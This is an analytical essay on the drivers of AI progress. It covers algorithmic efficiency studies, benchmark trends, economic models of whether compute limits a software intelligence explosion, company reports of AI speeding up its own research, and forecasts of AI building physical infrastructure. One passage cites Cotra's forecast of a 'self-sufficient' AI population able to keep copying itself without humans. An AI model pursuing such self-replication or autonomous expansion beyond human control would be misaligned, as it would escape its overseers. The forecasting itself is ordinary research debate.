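Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better methods had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern Transformer, swapped its components for older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gave a factor of 21.7 compared with a pre-Transformer network, but the changes together saved only a factor of 7.9 because some of them partly overlap. Adding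 published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

They then trained networks of different sizes, comparing the Transformer with the LSTM, a 1997 design that reads text in order and carries a memory forward. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The advantage from later refinements to the Transformer showed almost no such growth. They extended these trends to the largest training runs of 2023, which they put at about 10²² calculations, and got the following totals.

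| Change | Saving at 2023 scale | Share of total progress |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the other changes | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares are calculated with logarithms because the savings multiply. The "better balance" was between model size and the amount of training text, not a new kind of network. In 2020 OpenAI researchers had recommended using most additional compute for larger models, but in 2022 DeepMind researchers found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size. DeepMind's advice made hardly any difference to small models.

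If these figures are right, two changes account for 88% of the progress, and most of their value came from growth in computing power, so the measured pace of progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. A series of ever-larger Transformers seems to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer throughout.

The study's main weakness is that its headline figures extend a line about 100,000-fold beyond the data, because the largest LSTM runs used under 10¹⁷ calculations. Epoch AI calls an earlier version of this extrapolation heroic. A small error in the slope would change the result greatly, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might make large LSTMs more competitive. Their study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models and the unusually fast fall in training loss during 2026.

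### A Transformer in 1995, or in 2027

A scale-dependent idea is of little use to an early inventor. By the made-up numbers above, the Transformer would not have helped a network the size of LeCun's, and researchers in 1995 would probably have tried it, seen nothing special and moved on. That extrapolates the trend a long way, but there is direct evidence for the general point. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research in which LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small sizes.

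The Transformer would have saved much more compute if it had been invented later. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, each year of delay would have increased the Transformer's saving by about half, and ten years would have increased it almost 70-fold. The first Transformer would then have looked like the sudden arrival in Shulman and Sandberg's argument. In practice the overhang would have been smaller than this implies, since companies bought so many chips partly because Transformers used them well.

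Sanderson and colleagues ran a small test of how the effects of other improvements change with model size. They trained models with about 50 million and about 110 million parameters and compared how soon each version reached a given loss. A figure above 1 means the change saved compute, and a figure below 1 means it wasted compute.

| Change | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each word looks at only some of the others) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
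| Multi-query attention (parts of the model share memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation (keeps internal numbers in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (a better way to mark word order) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two plus FlashAttention (faster use of chip memory) | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse and multi-query attention made the smaller model worse and did almost no harm to the larger one, as one would expect of changes that help mainly at large scale. But the other changes, which Sanderson and colleagues call "compute-independent", lost about half of their combined advantage when the model doubled in size. The figures for the larger model are also puzzling, because both kinds of attention ended with a slightly lower loss than the unmodified model, so they should have scored at least 1. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

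The paper's estimates from published results do fit the pattern in Gundlach and colleagues' work, since the big savings came from methods that need big computers. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the Transformer reduced the compute needed 20- to 50-fold. Their estimate is 7- to 11-fold for *mixture of experts*, in which only part of a large network works on each word, and about 1.7-fold each for rotary embeddings and layer normalisation. They still conclude that progress would continue if the supply of compute stopped growing, because the smaller improvements work at any scale.

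Researchers also have trouble recognising ideas that work well only at large scale. A laboratory that tests ideas on small models will reject some that would have been excellent on large ones, and it can find out which only by paying for large runs. Compute is then a prerequisite for discovering these ideas as well as for using them. If a small team does make a sudden breakthrough, the method will probably be one that already works well on a small computer.

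### The part that data played

Neither of these studies tested better training data in its own experiments. Patel and Han did so in September 2026, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained models on different combinations of the best-known public recipe for building a language model and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They then scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. In runs of up to 10¹⁹ calculations, newer text cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

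In 2019 the training text was a collection of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025 it came from the whole web, filtered by a program trained to recognise useful pages. The text is a prerequisite, but the filtering method is an idea, a fairly simple one that took a lot of trial and error.

Patel and Han consider the two kinds of gain mostly independent, but their own figures suggest some overlap. Independent gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to about 44-fold. The newest recipe and newest text together improved efficiency by only 57% a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined changes.

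Patel and Han also warn against dismissing research on model design, much of which kept large training runs from failing by preventing numbers from growing out of control or memory from running out. This let developers use more compute, but it didn't improve the results from a given amount. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering of training data matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text.

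Some estimates of progress are higher. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the invention of the Transformer can't explain this drop. Better data and many small improvements may explain much of it, and engineers can also shorten training time by keeping their chips busier. Epoch AI's best guess for overall software progress, including data, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. That range is too wide to say precisely how much of AI's progress came from ideas.

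Broadly, it was mostly a lack of compute and data that held AI back, with the Transformer as the main exception. This looks like the hardware-limited case Shulman and Sandberg describe, since developers have trained their leading models on about as much compute as they could justify buying. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also treats the historical record as support for forecasting AI from computing power. This doesn't rule out a simpler and better algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects. But it means that language models are already using much of the hardware that would otherwise be idle when such an algorithm arrived, and that the algorithm would have to outperform them by a wide margin to cause a jump.

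### A steady trend and a sudden score

If hardware and many small improvements set the pace, abilities should arrive fairly smoothly. The best-known measure of how AI abilities grow comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *time horizon* as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly involving software, then gave models the same tasks.

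METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time of models' time horizons since GPT-2 at 196 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent doubling time of about 110 days. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Progress has clearly sped up, but it has been spread over many models, with none far above the rest.

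The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never moved by as much as 10%. A consistent error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. A bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the forecast lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and Naam finds that the gap is growing.

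Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have not followed a smooth trend. The test puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 70.3% on that setup.

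Steady improvement can produce a rise like this when a task requires many correct steps. Suppose a puzzle takes ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step wrong 74% of the time will solve about one puzzle in a million. If its error rate then halves four times, it will solve about 1% of puzzles after the first halving, then 13%, 38% and 62%. Anyone watching only the score would see almost no progress for years and then a leap, although the error rate had been falling at a steady pace.

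METR's tasks range from very short to very long, so at any time models can do some easily, cannot do others, and are just starting to succeed at a few. This spreads the change from failure to success over many years. When a test's puzzles are all about equally hard, models go from failing nearly all of them to solving most of them in a much shorter time.

Part of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 also came from how people ran the test. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored lower than OpenAI expected. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense long histories instead of losing them. This tripled the score without any change to the model. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels, while leading models using the official setup had solved none beyond the first. A similar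 setup raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%.

This is a small overhang, because the model already had the ability and a simple change in how people used it made that ability visible at once. It also shows that a low score can understate what a model can do, since the same model could look nearly helpless or quite capable depending on whether it still had access to its most recent reasoning.

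*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay from August 2026, objects more broadly to reading the speed of progress from a chart. A higher score is some evidence that one model is better than another, but it doesn't show how much better. Going from 1% to 70% may take less improvement than going from 70% to 71%, or far more. METR's measure has a more natural unit, hours of human work, but nobody has shown that going from one hour to two is as large an advance as going from 20 to 40.

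We can't use the standard AI Impacts applies to other technologies to say whether scores on ARC-AGI-3 jumped, because the test is too new to have an earlier trend. METR's time-horizon measure has an earlier trend, but it is so steep that a discontinuity would be hard to recognise. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a model that multiplied the time horizon by 100 overnight would be only two years ahead of schedule. A ten-year jump would require multiplying the horizon by about 10 billion.

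## Whether automated AI research is limited by computing power

A lack of chips or data has held AI back more often than a lack of ideas. But people have supplied nearly all the ideas, and the number of human researchers is limited. If AI systems could do this research, a company could run enormous numbers of them on chips it already owns. Better software would make these systems more capable or let them run on less computing power, so they would find the next improvement sooner. Forecasters call a runaway loop of this kind, on a fixed stock of hardware, a *software intelligence explosion*. It could stall if testing each idea still requires an experiment that uses a lot of computing power.

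### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists use a *production function* to describe how inputs combine to produce an output. Both sides of this debate use

*Y* = [*αL*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*K*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *Y* is the speed of software progress, *L* is research labour (human or AI) and *K* is the compute available for research. All three equal 1 today, so *Y* = 10 means progress ten times as fast as now. The weight on labour, *α*, lies between 0 and 1.

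The number *ρ* describes how easily one input can replace the other. At *ρ* = 1 they are interchangeable. When *ρ* is very negative, they are like bicycle frames and wheels, and extra frames are useless without extra wheels. At *ρ* = 0 the formula becomes *L*^*α* × *K*^(1 − *α*), and each extra unit of labour helps, but less than the one before.

If *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With *K* fixed at 1, the sum inside the brackets therefore approaches 1 − *α*, and *Y* can never exceed (1 − *α*)^(1/*ρ*). For *α* = 0.5 and *ρ* = −0.2, that ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32. The table shows how fast progress would be with the same compute and more labour.

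| *ρ* | Twice the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 1.41 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 1.37 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The column for twice the labour shows why *ρ* is hard to measure. Doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 33% if *ρ* is −1 and by 41% if it is 0, a difference that messy data could easily hide. Yet if *ρ* is −1, progress can never go more than twice as fast, however many researchers are added, while if it is 0, there is no limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that studies of other industries often cover only a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital. Using them to predict the effect of a thousandfold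 increase is a very long extrapolation.

The ceiling also depends on *α*, which Forethought sets at 0.5 and treats as less important. But at *ρ* = −0.2, the ceiling is about 6 if *α* is 0.3 and about 411 if *α* is 0.7. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, *α* equals labour's current share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would put the ceiling at about 7.6 instead of 32.

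Epoch AI has used this reasoning to doubt that a software intelligence explosion would get far. It borrowed an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to *ρ* = −0.4, which gives a ceiling of about 6, and argued that the loop would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient. According to Forethought, economists' estimates for other activities run from about −1.2 to −0.15, with ceilings from about 2 to 100.

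### Reasons to expect a higher ceiling

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, thinks *ρ* is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. One reason is that the manufacturing studies measure the effect of more workers, while automated researchers could also be cleverer and think faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if the median is right, better staff alone would speed up progress slightly more than the ceiling for *ρ* = −0.4 allows.

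Davidson also argues that more efficient software lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many experiments of the same quality. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative enough. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute, yet progress in algorithms did not slow down.

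This is a good argument against the view that large experiments alone set the pace. But the leading companies' staff doubled or tripled each year for part of that time, which may have made up for having fewer large experiments. Much of the measured progress also came from methods whose advantage grows with model size. We can therefore infer little from the past ten years about how fast algorithms would improve if the largest runs stopped growing.

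Davidson also draws on the difference between the short run and the long run. A factory that suddenly doubles its workforce has too few machines, but over the years its managers can find methods that suit more workers, so long-run estimates of *ρ* are closer to 0. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. They might still need experiments to find the best new way of working, and those would take computing time.

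Finally, Davidson finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. An unlimited number of brilliant researchers could improve every part of the software, design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop the unpromising ones early. Davidson thinks all this would probably speed up progress at least tenfold. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, and Davidson accepts that a lower ceiling could be reasonably defended.

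Davidson estimates a 10 to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, defined as a 100,000-fold gain in *effective compute* (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) within a year and without new hardware. If software now becomes ten times as efficient each year, that gain would require progress five times as fast as today's, and if it becomes three times as efficient, more than ten times as fast. Neither is possible if progress can speed up at most 4-fold, but both are if the ceiling is 32-fold, at least until ideas become harder to find.

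Davidson adds that values of *ρ* between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. In the table, the results seem to diverge earlier. With 1,000 times the labour, progress is three times as fast at *ρ* = 0 as at *ρ* = −0.2.

### Estimates from AI companies' spending

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how replaceable compute is in AI research. They collected 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, so they could check how strongly the companies shifted from staff towards compute.

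Whitfill and Wu estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, which equals 1/(1 − *ρ*). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company's ratio of compute to staff rises by *σ*%. Research has a ceiling if *σ* is below 1, but not if *σ* is above 1, which means that *ρ* is positive. They estimated *σ* in two ways, once with total research compute as the input and once with the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest training runs.

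| Data used | *σ* for compute | *σ* for large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All, with compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

In the main estimate for compute, the substitution parameter *ρ* is about 0.6, which implies that AI labour could replace compute without limit. For large experiments, the estimates of the elasticity of substitution are below zero, which is impossible in the model, but the main one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers are useless unless the company can also run more large experiments.

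The same spending can support both conclusions. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by giving each employee 400 times as much of it. Then *σ* is about 2.6, and the company seems very willing to replace labour with compute. But suppose its largest training runs have also become 400 times as big. Each employee then has the same number of large experiments as before, and each experiment costs 40 times as much relative to wages. The company has not replaced any experiments with labour despite their higher price, so by this measure *σ* is zero.

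Which estimate to believe depends on whether researchers need large experiments, which cannot be determined from the spending data. Whitfill and Wu note that if total compute were the right input, accounting for the size of the largest runs should not have changed *σ*, but it changed *σ* a great deal. But their data on compute are better than their data on large experiments. They had a figure for how OpenAI divided its compute between research and training in 2024, about one to three, and assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. They admit that the estimate for large experiments "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A mistake of the same size every year would not affect *σ*, but such a large disagreement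 about a single year leaves little reason to be confident that the ratio stayed constant.

The last row of the table also weakens the optimistic result. Whitfill and Wu describe this estimate as similar to their main one, but the main estimate is above 1, while this one is 0.89, which implies a ceiling of about 325. Its margin of error includes 1, however, so it is also compatible with no ceiling.

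Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive and suggest experiments. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers or twice the chips. Doubling the researchers would reveal little, because the speeds in the table hardly differ at that point. Their suggestion to use AI labour is more promising, because a company can give one team 1,000 times as much of it as another, which it could not do with people.

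### When the loop would speed itself up

A small version of the feedback loop already exists. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system built on language models, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. Such gains can build into an explosion only if they come faster than new ideas become harder to find.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine this condition in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They compare how fast software improves with how fast research effort has to grow to keep it improving. The *returns to research* are

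*r* = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

In their simple model, once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if *r* is below 1.

Suppose software efficiency doubles in six months, which lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If each doubling takes 1.4 times as much work as the last, *r* is about 2, and the next doublings take just over four months, then three, then about two. By this arithmetic, efficiency would become infinite within 21 months, so some physical limit would have to stop the growth first. If each doubling instead takes four times as much work as the last, *r* is 0.5. The doublings then take six months, a year and two years, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

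Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. They chose this figure as a compromise between eight months for training, which leaves out improvements made to a model after training, and about four months for running a model, which includes some savings from cheaper hardware. They measure research effort by the number of human researchers and conclude that *r* is probably above 1.

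But those researchers also had more and more chips, so some of the progress came from compute. Cunningham and colleagues count staff and experimental compute together as research effort. By their figures, software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1, right on the boundary.

Their model also drops the assumption that doubling efficiency is the same as doubling the number of researchers. More efficient training produces a more capable AI model, and the effect on progress depends on how much more research the company gets done with it. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. They calculate that progress would become self-sustaining if each additional point on the index raised research effort by at least 15%.

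The observed figure is about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, whereas 15% a point would have multiplied research effort more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, which would make the true figure even lower. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and they believe the benefit of each extra point is increasing.

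The threshold is as uncertain as the observed figure. It depends on the assumption that software becomes three times as efficient each year. If efficiency actually grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and research effort has grown no faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the threshold falls to about 7% and the current 9% would be enough. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found for small models, the threshold rises to about 42%. The lower rate may be more relevant to a software intelligence explosion, because some methods work best at large scale, and a company with a fixed stock of chips could not keep training larger models to benefit from them.

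Progress could also accelerate for a while and then stall. Suppose half the compute in a training run goes on operations that AI systems are good at improving, and the other half on operations they can't improve. Even if AI systems eliminated the first half entirely, the whole run would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt", and expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to check.

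*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a similar limit on labour. If research needs ten kinds of task and AI can do only nine of them, extra copies of the AI will soon be waiting for people to do the tenth. More efficient software allows more copies to run, but only more capable software reduces the share of tasks that need people. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can show when AI could replace human researchers but not whether a lack of chips would then hold the research back.

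The missing input might also be data. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that most work outside programming has no record to practise on. The internet is full of code, but for tasks like negotiating or running a company, it mostly has descriptions of how to do them rather than step-by-step records of people doing them. Reed expects automated research in an isolated data centre to raise test scores without improving real work as much. This is a stronger objection to AI becoming superhuman at everything than to the loop, because AI research consists largely of programming and experiments that a computer can score.

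### The fall in OpenAI's training loss

If AI were already speeding up its own development, the first signs might appear in *pretraining*, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how well the company's models have done this before any further training. Their *log-perplexity*, another name for loss, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a later model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain about the next token as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely options, compared with 2.1 for the later model.

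Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss figures for OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months of progress at the new rate equals more than five years at the old one. By AI Impacts' method, this put loss about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend by November 2026, with the gain spread across several models. The pace changed sharply, but the lead was well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

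The sevenfold ratio depends heavily on how slow the earlier period was. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of the early decline therefore came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when loss fell by 0.08 in a year or less. Between GPT-4 and the model that reached 0.76, it fell more slowly, by an average of about 0.04 a year. Over the whole period, progress looks more like a long pause followed by rapid catching up than like a steady pace that suddenly became seven times as fast.

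In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw explains the pause without crediting AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the March 2026 model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, human researchers solved the problems that had prevented larger runs, and OpenAI then used the chips it had accumulated in the meantime. This would be a compute overhang inside a single company. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but thinks anyone who credits AI should first rule it out.

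Part of the pattern could be a measurement error. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the figures may not account for this. If the new method divided the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token would contain more information and be harder to predict. An equally good model's loss per token would then rise from 0.91 to about 1.01, enough to hide several years of progress. The text sample was also small. It came from OpenAI's own code, so training on a better collection of code could lower the loss without any new idea about how to build models.

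A company can lower loss with a better algorithm, better data or more chips, so even with a perfect measurement of loss, researchers could not separate ideas from compute without knowing how much compute went into each model. Pachocki forecasts that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably happen as soon as 2027, which suggests that most of AI's contribution is still to come. He also expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the new rate and in nearly three years at the old one.

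Loss also doesn't measure anything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and noted that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared models that anyone can download. Among those with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as they did for the best such models overall. If leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, about half of recent progress would not appear in a loss chart.

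### What the companies report about their own pace

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its research, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

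Both statements can be true. If ideas become harder to find, a company may need to double its research effort each year just to maintain its pace. When AI supplies the extra effort, it is a major factor in every gain even though progress is no faster. The company may also have changed its view as newer models came into use. Neither statement measures how fast DeepMind would have progressed without AI, or with AI and fewer chips.

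Outsiders have looked more closely at Anthropic, but can't publish much of what they saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's assessors found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it.

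Anthropic's models began improving faster on the Epoch Capabilities Index in late 2025, and many people credit the company's coding agents. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's page of notes, offers another explanation. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were still too weak then to be the cause. Anthropic's rate may have doubled later because it too began applying reinforcement learning on a large scale. If AI had caused a separate acceleration, one might expect OpenAI's rate to have doubled a second time, but nostalgebraist sees no more than one doubling at either company.

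AI has made individual researchers more productive. Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes each researcher more than twice as productive. Under the production function with *ρ* = −0.2, doubling labour with the same compute would speed up progress by only 40%.

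There is some evidence about the quality of AI's ideas as well as the amount of code it writes. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared research decisions made by people and by Claude. Models released in 2025 did better than the people half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Better decisions about what to try would make each experiment more valuable, so a fixed supply of chips would limit research less.

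Companies must also divide their chips between running AI researchers and running experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1%, so it could still be small. But the increase suggests OpenAI expected some of its chips to contribute more to research by running AI workers than by running more experiments.

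## Turning AI designs into physical technologies

AI research happens almost entirely inside computers, so a company can start doing more of it as soon as it frees some chips. But engineers who receive the design for a new engine or medicine still have to make it, which may require materials, tools and factories that nobody has. Workshops in 1800 would have had the same problem with a perfect description of a reactor.

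### Cotra's forecast and Epoch AI's reply

Ajeya Cotra forecast that superhuman AI would produce near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. In a reply that Epoch AI published in July 2026, JS Denain and Anson Ho mainly question how long such things would take to build. The time must depend on the technology, since a nuclear weapon is much harder to develop than an axe.

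In January 2026, Cotra described a "self-sufficient" AI population in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, meaning one that could keep copying itself if every human died. Its robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build and repair the data centres and power stations. She thinks such a population is more likely than not within ten years.

Cotra also doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay automation of the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary skills, because AI companies adopt new tools eagerly and could take over the work of any supplier that was slow to automate. She calls this an open research problem. A later post on Planned Obsolescence separates AI research from AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants, and predicts that AI will take over research first.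 Automating production would then mainly require putting AI to work in enough places and manufacturing enough robots. Denain and Ho want somebody to estimate things like how long that manufacturing would take.

The proposed forecast has three steps. The first is to define one technology concretely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onwards. The second is to specify what the AI workers can do, what hardware each needs, how many there are, how fast they think and what robots they control. For example, each might match a human remote worker and run on one Nvidia H100 chip. The third is to estimate how long these workers would take, or what resources they would need. Repeating the estimate with workers who think 100 times faster would show how much of the delay comes from thinking. If the date hardly moved, something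 else would be the main constraint.

The method does not require predicting how a superintelligence would think. If a billion AI systems as good as top human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Smarter systems might succeed even if the expert-level ones could not, because they might find a route the others missed. But a negative answer for the expert-level systems would still show which extra abilities the smarter ones would need.

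Besides Tsiolkovskiy's rocket, Epoch AI cites Arthur C. Clarke's communications satellites as a success of this kind of reasoning. In 1945, about 19 years ahead of the technology, Clarke proposed three satellites that would circle the Earth once a day, high above the equator, so that each stayed over the same spot. Together they could relay radio and television almost everywhere. He got the orbit right but expected people to live on board and maintain the equipment. Transistors, invented in 1947, helped make the crew unnecessary. These successes are hand-picked, but Denain and Ho point out that it is easier to show that a technology has a plausible route than to predict its date.

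### A solar power system that doubles in weeks

Denain and Ho could think of only one person who had publicly done this kind of analysis with explicit assumptions about AI, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder asks how quickly a robot-run economy could expand its energy supply. He designs a solar power system meant to reproduce itself as fast as possible and calculates its *energy payback time*, how long it takes to produce the energy needed to build it.

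In his main example, electricity travels 1,000 km and batteries supply it at night. Building the system takes about 0.9 million joules for each watt of average output. The panels account for 0.15 million, the wires, converters and transmission lines for 0.57 million, and the batteries for 0.17 million. One watt is one joule per second, so the system generates as much energy as it took to build in 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days. If all its output went into building more of the same, the system would double in about seven days, which is 10.4 days multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2 (0.69).

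Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, largely because they are designed to last 25 years outdoors. Binder's panel has to last only one year. It is a plastic film, more like the sheeting farmers lay over soil than a normal panel, and weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Robots would unroll it on the ground and staple it down. The film contains two layers of *perovskite*, a crystal that absorbs light so strongly that a layer half a thousandth of a millimetre thick is enough. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into metal and release it by letting the iron rust.

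All of this requires a long chain of prerequisites, but no new physics. Binder counts 36 processes, including smelting aluminium, refining copper, and making transmission towers and silicon switches. Each needs its own plant, which takes energy and time to build. The table shows how the shortest possible doubling time grows as he includes more of the chain.

| What the estimate includes | Shortest doubling time |
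|---|---|
| Energy to make the panels, wires and batteries | 7 days |
| The same, plus the time materials spend in processing | 9 days |
| Energy to make the system and its factories, ignoring delays | 13 days |
| The same, plus processing time and time to build the factories | 16 days |
| Factories as energy-hungry as today's, ignoring delays | 32 days |

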